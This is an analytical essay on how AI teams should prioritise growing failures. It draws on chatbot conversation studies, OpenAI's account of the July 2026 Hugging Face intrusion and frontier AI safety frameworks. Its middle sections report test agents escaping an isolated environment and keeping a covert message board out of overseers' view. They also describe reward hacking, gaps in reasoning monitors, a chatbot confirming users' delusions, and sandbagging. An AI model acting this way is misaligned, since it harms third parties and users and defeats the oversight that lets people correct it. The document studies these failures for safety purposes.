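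A team can rarely tell where the ceiling is while the problem is still growing. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) asks whether anyone can forecast the turning point of a spreading epidemic, and its answer begins "No, they can't." Castro and colleagues fitted a model to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched past cases well, but its plausible forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26% chance that the existing lockdown would bring cases to a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, after Spain had tightened the rules. The uncertainty remained even with perfect artificial data, and Castro and colleagues warn that a bend in the curve does not prove that an epidemic is under control.

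Overestimating growth is also a common mistake. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* notes that models which assume exponential growth can greatly overestimate an epidemic's size, because people change their behaviour and governments intervene. But the alarming early forecasts probably also helped bring about the international response. The best approach for an AI team is probably to calculate the crossing time with and without a plausible ceiling on growth. If work would have to start now in both cases, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If it would have to start now only under exponential growth, the team might begin with a stopgap that takes little effort or the first stage of the repair.

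Most small problems may never grow, and a team that treated every one as a future disaster would get very little done. Suppose a company knows of many failure modes that each cause five failures a week, and the rate will double every two months for one in fifty of them and stay level for the rest. A growing one causes about 3,900 failures in its first year and a steady one 260, so the average is about 330, compared with 20,800 for problem A. If the team knows only the size of a small problem, it should leave that problem alone and work on A.

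This is a good argument against fixing small problems just in case, but a much weaker one against counting them, since counting usually takes far less work than repairing and may identify the one in fifty. Even then, severity matters. In the simulations by Müller and colleagues, the cheapest response to a sufficiently mild disease was to do nothing, however fast it spread at first. A chatbot's overuse of a certain word may likewise never do enough harm to justify a large repair.

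### Waiting for better tools

Waiting may also make sense because the repair will be easier later. Toby Ord, then at Oxford University, made this case for research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future. He argued that specific work on a distant risk could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. Researchers might choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, someone else might do the work anyway, or later tools might make it easier. Ord also gave a reason to start early. Some work has many stages that must be done in order, so adding people at the end doesn't help much.

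Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that the date of a risk is uncertain. If it comes early, fewer people will have worked on it, so each extra unit of work should make more difference. Cotton-Barratt compared preparing for advanced AI within 20 years with preparing for it 20 to 70 years away. In the median estimates from a few colleagues, the early case was 0.22 times as likely, but present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant and the late case would receive ten times the resources. Extra work on the early case was therefore about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, favoured the late case by about 1.5 to 1. The estimates are rough, but the reasoning applies to problem B. If the team is unsure whether B will overtake A in one year or three, it should give the one-year case more weight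 than its probability alone justifies, because there will be more time to prepare if B takes three years.

AI may make repairs faster. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an early test in April 2026, in which copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. They closed 97% of a performance gap on small models, compared with 23% for human researchers, but their best method did not significantly improve a production model. The results were better a few months later, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate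 alignment failures*. Claude Sonnet 5 also closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model.

If repairs generally became this quick, the argument for starting early would be much weaker. With a lead time of two weeks instead of 26, the deadline for starting on B would move from week 29 to week 53, long after the 80% rule had selected it. But the 60 hours covered the search for a training method, using benchmarks that already existed. Anthropic notes that some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them. This is likely true of a small problem that has just started to grow. A sensible compromise may be to build the benchmark early and leave the repair until later.

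If a team waits ten weeks for a better tool, it will fix B sooner only if the tool shortens the repair by more than ten weeks. A smaller saving could still be worthwhile if it frees engineers for other work, but users will experience B for longer.

### When the plain ranking is still right

The plain ranking works well when the problems grow at about the same pace, or when they change slowly compared with the time a repair takes. This is probably true of many faults in an AI product with a stable group of users and a model that rarely changes.

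Following the Pareto chart can also be right when a small problem is going to overtake a large one. Suppose there is only one team, and A and B each take 26 weeks to fix. If the team starts with A in week 0, it finishes B in week 52, and the two problems cause about 14,300 failures in the meantime. If it starts with B, they cause about 21,200. The team should therefore fix A first, even though B is growing quickly, because it can still finish B before B would have overtaken A.

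Fixing B first becomes the better choice sooner than the chart suggests. If the team is busy with something else until week 14, it should start with B, even though B then causes only about 15 failures a week, less than 4% of the total. Starting with A would leave B growing until week 66, when it would cause almost 1,000 failures a week. That calculation assumes B keeps doubling for another year, which is a lot to assume. If B leveled off at a modest number of failures a week, the team should start with A again.

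The calculation also assumes that a repair takes the same time whenever it starts. Delay may make a repair harder, as other software comes to depend on the faulty behaviour, or easier, as the team gains practice. *A new exact algorithm for solving single machine scheduling problems* (2018) studies both effects together. For two jobs, it proves that a condition determines whether starting with the one that deteriorates faster finishes the work sooner or later. If practice doesn't speed up the work, the faster-deteriorating job always goes first.

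## Evidence that small AI problems have grown

Showing that a failure has grown requires counting it at least twice in the same way, and AI developers don't always keep the records for this. For example, Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether its chatbot, Claude, was distorting users' beliefs more often than before. The company keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers couldn't check those from a year earlier. Instead, they looked for a trend in conversations that users had chosen to rate, which are a less representative sample.

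### Conversations that distort beliefs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: leading them to false beliefs, taking over their moral judgements, or taking over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

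A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distortion of reality, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated as severe would still pass. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

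Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common of the three severe forms, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Usually Claude agreed too readily rather than inventing things. In one pattern, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following them, and over dozens of exchanges Claude treated coincidences as proof. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users had ended relationships or moved house, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. The true figure is probably higher, because people who act on a false belief don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

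At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. Rates also vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A team that mostly reads coding conversations would hardly ever see the problem.

To measure the trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer, then fell at the end of the period.

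Sharma and colleagues attribute only part of the rise to a shift towards riskier subjects, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened gradually, over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings. Better models could also have produced some of the rise. If Claude makes fewer plain mistakes, fewer people click the thumbs-down button over a broken answer, and troubled conversations become a larger share of the remaining ratings.

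This is fairly good evidence that the failure became more common among rated conversations, but weak evidence about how fast it grew among all conversations, and too weak to estimate a doubling time from. Repeating the December count on a random week a few months later would be a much better test. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other companies could do the same with their own chatbots.

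### Why approval scores hide this failure

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average, for all three forms of distortion. A company therefore may not be able to rely on its users to report a chatbot that misleads them.

Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations a month, and approve of 80% of the ordinary ones and 85% of those that distort beliefs. If 100 conversations distort beliefs, users give 1,995 thumbs down, only 15 of them to the distorting conversations. If the distorting conversations then increase tenfold to 1,000, the total falls to 1,950 and the company's approval score rises slightly.

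A Pareto chart of complaints would therefore put this failure near the bottom, and reviewing the chart regularly would not help much. Ratings are also least useful where the harm is greatest. Approval was above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. People complain once they realise something went wrong, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it.

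Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so users may have liked the sympathy and not the distortion. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Approval affects training as well as ranking, because developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will prefer and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model to choose among the answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answers neither reduced the share of disempowering ones nor raised it much, so a developer could not rely on this preference model to remove the failure. The result is only a rough indication, because the prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was inconsistent.

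The researchers found the failure because they had a model read conversations whether or not anyone had complained. Counts made this way are probably the only ones worth charting for a failure that users enjoy.

### A loss that no single conversation contains

Even a perfect reading of every conversation would miss *gradual disempowerment*, a problem Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. In Sharma and colleagues' summary of the argument, AI systems become better than people at more and more kinds of work, including cultural work, and displace them from roles in the economy and other institutions. Those institutions currently depend on people, which gives people some power to keep them in line with human values, but that power weakens as the institutions come to depend on people less.

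This can happen without any individual conversation going wrong. Suppose a newspaper lets an AI system choose a tenth of its stories this year and nine-tenths in five years, and an editor would have been happy with every choice. An error analysis would find no errors, but by the end the newspaper may have no editors left who could take the job back. To notice the change, someone would have to measure the share of decisions people still make, or how easily they could reverse one, and neither is a property of an individual conversation.

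The two problems may be connected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI assistants will first compete with people working alone. If the assisted people win, and the assistants have distorted their values or beliefs, more of the economy's work will reflect those distortions. But they note that people could lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe without any such distortion.

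Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about the future, so it should not count as evidence that a small problem has already grown. The argument is relevant to Pareto analysis because it describes harms that don't fit naturally on a chart of failures, however carefully the analyst weights the bars.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest recent case of minor events preceding a serious one is the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could find and use security flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but agents running on the two models escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The research model did most of the damage.

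The events below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI released the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training receives a task that it can't complete without internet access. It tries to get round the restriction and fails. |
| 12–13 May | Another agent leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others find the note and add their own, creating an improvised message board. |
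| 26 May | Agents reach the internet in ways OpenAI did not intend. Around this time, an internal team notices messages on the board and forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace the activity to the test and decide that it can continue. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy activity brings the service down. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it. |
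| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects the activity to the intrusion. |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and says it did not affect its customers' data.

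The earlier events are *precursors*, minor events that share a cause with a later, more serious one. In May and again in July, agents that could not solve a task in the intended way looked for help outside the task. The first attempts had trivial consequences, so a ranking by harm would have put a note about a missing file below almost any other fault. Similarly, the overfilled tower at Texas City ranked below falls and cuts until it exploded.

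OpenAI had time to act on the precursors. The internal team noticed the behaviour about six and a half weeks before the intrusion, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI shut down all work involving the research model's family within about four days. The crossing-time formula would have added little, since the quickest remedy was to stop the tests. OpenAI lacked a reason to think that the early events were serious enough to act on.

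### Why the monitors were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It applied them to many of its main training runs and to most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not to the tests in which the incident occurred. According to OpenAI, the monitoring programme had focused more on coding than on research.

That may have been a reasonable way to distribute monitoring if risk depended mainly on the amount of use. But these tests gave a very capable model tasks that encouraged it to break into systems. OpenAI had also left out several safeguards its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. In a later test, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

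Two employees warned OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. If this account is accurate, lack of information was only part of the problem.

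OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the estimate somewhat overstates how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar behaviour, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the investigation.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier events in May and June therefore depends largely on OpenAI.

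### Whether capability trends gave warning

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, argues that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone. Several independent tests had already shown that the best models could find unknown flaws in real software and combine them to take over realistic networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network. It estimated that these attacks would take human experts several working days.

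On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos scored far above the trend of earlier models. A team that extended that trend would have underestimated both models, so testing them gave a much more useful warning than a forecast would have.

Most of those tests showed only what a model could do when asked to attack, whereas the Hugging Face agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. There were some signs of that tendency too. Epoch AI mentions a model at the UK AI Security Institute that received an impossible challenge by accident, tried to get into the testing infrastructure and set off a security alert. But Epoch AI thinks the exact details of the July incident would have been hard to predict, which seems right.

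### A growing problem or a common cause

The incident can be read as the kind of problem the Safety and Reliability Society warned about, one that starts small and grows. The training records give this reading some support. In a later review of one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, for example, had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

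The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents, by contrast, stayed roughly constant during training, while the serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. If agents sent 1,000 unauthorised messages every week while the number sharing forbidden data rose from 5 to 50, a single bar for unauthorised messages would stay at 1,000. Even a team that compared its charts every week would miss the increase unless it split the bar by severity.

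People did notice this growth. An internal team saw the agents' behaviour in May, staff on call investigated the alert in June, and engineers repaired the damage in July. Similar behaviour was also known elsewhere. In May 2026, METR published a report on agents inside four AI companies. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some of those agents had escaped from their test environments. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic in April and OpenAI in May had each described a model escaping its restricted environment, though Anthropic's model had been told to try.

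On the other reading, the incident came from reward hacking, a very common problem that looked minor because most of its effects were minor. OpenAI describes cheating on the test as a primary driver of the intrusion. It also calls reward hacking a common problem in training and testing, and most of the hacks it sees are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website.

Ranking failures by cause rather than by effect can make a large difference. Suppose a developer records 1,000 failures by its agents in a week.

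| Effect | Failures | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Task left unfinished | 300 | Agent loses track of a long task |
| Answer copied from a website | 260 | Reward hacking |
| Output in the wrong format | 200 | Unclear instructions |
| Tests altered | 180 | Reward hacking |
| Restricted system probed | 50 | Reward hacking |
| Note left for another agent | 10 | Reward hacking |

When the failures are grouped by effect, unfinished tasks come first, and the four largest categories make up 94% of the total. Probing and notes, the two failures most like the precursors of the intrusion, come last and fall outside the vital few. When the failures are grouped by cause, reward hacking comes first with 500 failures, which include the probing and the notes.

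The events of early July are the best evidence for this second reading. OpenAI treated the outage as a security incident. It closed the route the agents had used, revoked their access and rebuilt the service. These steps dealt with the effect, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and the same habit of looking elsewhere for answers. A day after the tests resumed, they had a new message board and a new way out. OpenAI's own view later moved toward this reading. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later understood that it came from models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

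But ranking by cause probably would not have been enough. OpenAI had already invested heavily in finding reward hacks and had patched most of those it found, yet patching one shortcut does not stop a model from looking for another. If two failures are grouped only when one repair would remove both, a hack fixed on a website and a hack fixed in a test script are separate failures, even though both are reward hacking. They belong in one group if the repair is training the model to stop and report that it can't do the task. OpenAI is now expanding this kind of training.

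A cause can also be too broad to be useful. "Imperfect training" would come first on almost any chart of AI failures, but it wouldn't help an engineer decide what to fix. OpenAI lists three causes in this case besides reward hacking: persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on each other's goals. Some agents read the message board, recognised that the others were doing something wrong and refused to join in.

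Sorting the same events a third way would have given a more specific answer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is more concentrated than the 80/20 rule, so an easy first step might be to remove the tasks that may be impossible or give agents a safe way to abandon them. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might have no solution. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when allowed to reason for longer. The failure could therefore become more common as developers give agents longer tasks, even if the models stay the same.

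On balance, the common cause explains more of the incident than unnoticed growth does, although the serious forms of the behaviour did increase during training. The plain ranking would have failed in either case, because it would have classified the early events by their small effects.

### What hindsight adds

Knowing the outcome makes the early signs look clearer than they were. The alert of 27 June concerned suspicious network activity during a test of hacking ability, where some suspicious activity is normal. Judging the decision to continue would require knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

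The growth figures have a similar weakness. OpenAI reviewed this training run because the run had helped produce a model that caused an incident. If OpenAI had looked at every behaviour in every run, it would presumably have found many that became more common for a while but caused no problems. It also searched with monitors it had already adjusted to find this behaviour.

Acting on an alert can still make sense when most alerts are false alarms. Suppose one such alert in 100 precedes an intrusion that does $20 million of damage, and stopping the test would prevent it. Stopping at every alert would then prevent an average of $200,000 in damage each time, so if a pause costs $50,000 in lost work, the team should pause, even though 99 of every 100 pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. But nobody could have known that rate in June 2026, because nothing like the intrusion had happened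 before.

In the weeks after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These disclosures make it less likely that the incident was an isolated accident, but they don't show how often such behaviour occurs or how quickly it is growing.

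### A count that doubled without the same rise in harm

A rising count does not always mean a growing danger, as the record of software vulnerabilities shows. Researchers publish the flaws they find in a public list called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

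Most of these flaws were presumably in the software before anyone found them. Finding a flaw lets the software's maker repair it, so a longer list can be a sign that software is becoming safer. Attackers also use only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck put that share at about 1.4% in 2026, about the same as before. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a share of about 1% for flaws discovered by AI.

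However, if attackers used 1.4% of the flaws in both years, the number they used rose from about 670 to about 1,400 because the total grew. The 1.4% figure alone therefore does not show that the danger stayed the same.

A different source suggests a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported an analysis by Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37%, so the exploited share had fallen by about a third. The two counts can be far apart. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft published 975 advisories about flaws, and attackers had already used three of the flaws. In October it published 1,415, and attackers had used one.

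The government's list is incomplete, though. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes attacks on a widely used medical records system. Attackers began using five of its flaws within 24 hours of their entry in the CVE list, but none of the system's flaws appeared on the government's list. The number of published flaws is also hard to interpret, because more organisations may now add entries. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, does not calculate figures such as 1.4% by dividing one count by the other.

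Harm from software flaws probably grew, but by less than the headline count suggests, though this may change. Talos expects the surge of discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. If it does, extending the doubling into future years would overstate the problem. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

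A security team with 1,415 advisories to deal with in a month can't give them all the same attention, and the growth of the list doesn't help it choose. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends setting priorities by evidence that attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the affected systems are, and what an attack would do to the business. An AI developer whose new monitor detects twice as many failures has a similar problem. It can run the old monitor on the same conversations, and if the old monitor's count hasn't changed, the increase probably came from better detection.

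## How AI developers set safety priorities

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies describing the dangers they prepare for, and do not rank failures by count in them. A developer usually starts from a disaster that a future model might help cause, works out what abilities the model would need, and tests for them. If a model reaches a set level of ability, called a *capability threshold*, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before training it further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features these policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a procedure for updating the policy.

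### Five tests for the list

OpenAI has published unusually explicit rules for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document from December 2023, defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates passes five tests:

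- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: at least one plausible scenario reaches the level of severe harm defined above.
- *Net new*: without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
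- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Three areas meet all the tests and form OpenAI's *Tracked Categories*: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Five more could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the tests. These *Research Categories* are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly when evaluated), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI studies them, looks for ways to measure them, and may later move them to the tracked list.

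None of the five tests concerns how often a failure has occurred. A model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon crosses a threshold even if no one has used the model that way.

Because the fifth test uses the word "or", a slow harm that nobody can undo still passes, while one that people can repair fails, however large it becomes. A harm that nobody can measure well fails the second test. The table below applies the tests to five cases. OpenAI placed the first two, and the other placements follow from its wording.

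| Harm | Deciding test | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Help for a novice making a known biological weapon | Passes all five | Tracked |
| Help with a nuclear weapon | Measurable | Research |
| Institutions slowly slipping out of human control | Measurable | Research at most |
| Large economic damage that builds up slowly and can be repaired | Instantaneous or irremediable | Research at most |
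| Four wrong medicine doses a week | Severe | Neither |

A growing risk can pass the "net new" test, which covers scale and cost as well as kind. Criminals could already attack computer networks in 2021, but a model that let them attack far more networks at once could still qualify. Growth in use alone does not count, because the model's capabilities stay the same. A chatbot that gains ten times as many users and gives ten times as many wrong doses crosses no threshold.

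The most disputed omission is persuasion, which the first version of the framework tracked but the second left off both lists. OpenAI said that many of the problems need societal solutions and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It addresses persuasion by limiting political uses of its products and investigating influence campaigns.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, traces the omission to the fifth test. It accepts that a harm people can address after it starts may not belong on the list, but argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that nothing needed fixing, so a harm that was reversible in theory would continue in practice. The ratings of Claude conversations weakly support this argument, because users who had adopted false beliefs tended to approve of the conversations that confirmed them. The fifth test covers whether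 a remedy is feasible, but not whether anyone will want to use it or how long it will take.

### Allowing time to prepare

OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds in each area it tracks. A model with *High* capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with *Critical* capability opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

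For self-improvement, the High threshold is an early milestone. A model reaches it when its effect, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model might do no harm. OpenAI set the threshold there because the Critical level will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, which must be well advanced by the time a model reaches it. Work on problem B had to start while B was an eighth the size of A for the same reason.

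OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It treats any single test result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to draw out stronger performance.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement is less well timed. A model can reach it by becoming a superhuman research scientist or by speeding up progress. In the second case, OpenAI would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that the company would have built at least three more generations before it could confirm the speed-up. The speed-up criterion is meant as a backstop to the superhuman-researcher criterion, which should give earlier notice, but it would come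 too late to be much use.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI dropped them because it could release a model at either level, so they had played no part in its decisions. According to the critique, the change is regrettable because the full scale made it easier to see how dangerous a model was becoming. Knowing that a model had moved from Low to Medium would have helped anyone watching for growing risks. Outsiders can still compare test scores, since OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model.

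### The revision announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced it would revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted an approach that went beyond the existing framework and covered training as well as release.

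In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, rated Astra as the company's first Critical model, still under the 2025 framework. The update was late even though OpenAI had tracked this area from the start.

The threshold did lead to expensive action. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A count of Astra's past harms could not have justified these steps. But it is hard to say how much the threshold contributed, because OpenAI was also responding to an intrusion that had already happened.

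By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published a third version, so the 2025 framework remains current. The company has described parts of its new approach separately. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. It wants something like these before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

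OpenAI's November document comes closer to the counting approach in one respect. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and looks for such incidents itself instead of waiting for employees to report them. If OpenAI records these cases consistently, it will be able to count precursors, which it could not do from a list of capabilities.

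### How other lists compare

Other developers also build their lists from scenarios. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the list is not meant to be exhaustive. In the misalignment section, Anthropic argues explicitly that it has considered enough scenarios, which at least gives critics a claim to dispute.

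Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its own framework.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the code and a Californian law, covers all four. OpenAI therefore keeps two lists of risks, and the one for regulators includes manipulation, which the company's own framework leaves out. But OpenAI has set no capability levels for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks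 that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

The regulatory list also has a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a fault that killed one person in each of 60 incidents would not reach the threshold, although OpenAI's wording leaves room for other kinds of severe harm. The EU code itself makes more allowance for risks that grow. Its list of features that help make a risk systemic includes increasing with a model's reach, compounding other harms and being hard to reverse.

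Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately but keeps both in its report, whereas OpenAI's fifth test rules out tracking a slow, reversible threat. Anthropic also separately considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms across many tasks. No single piece of poor work would matter much, so this is a rare case of a developer planning for harm that accumulates. One limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.

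OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant, with no fixed interval. Its Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, management decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The number of specialists who support this work is unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report.

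The EU code leads to a firmer timetable. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will assess its governance framework at least once a year and consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. This may be frequent enough for the list of categories, but it is slow for a particular failure, since a problem that doubles every two months grows eightfold in six months and 64-fold in a year.

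In May 2024, Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework, which tied reviews to progress. The company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning, using early-warning tests that left a safety margin until the next round. This design accounts for both the time between reviews and the growth during that time.

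### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its previous risk report and the August one. A company that revises its own thresholds has a conflict of interest, so it matters whether outsiders can check the result.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a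 higher risk.

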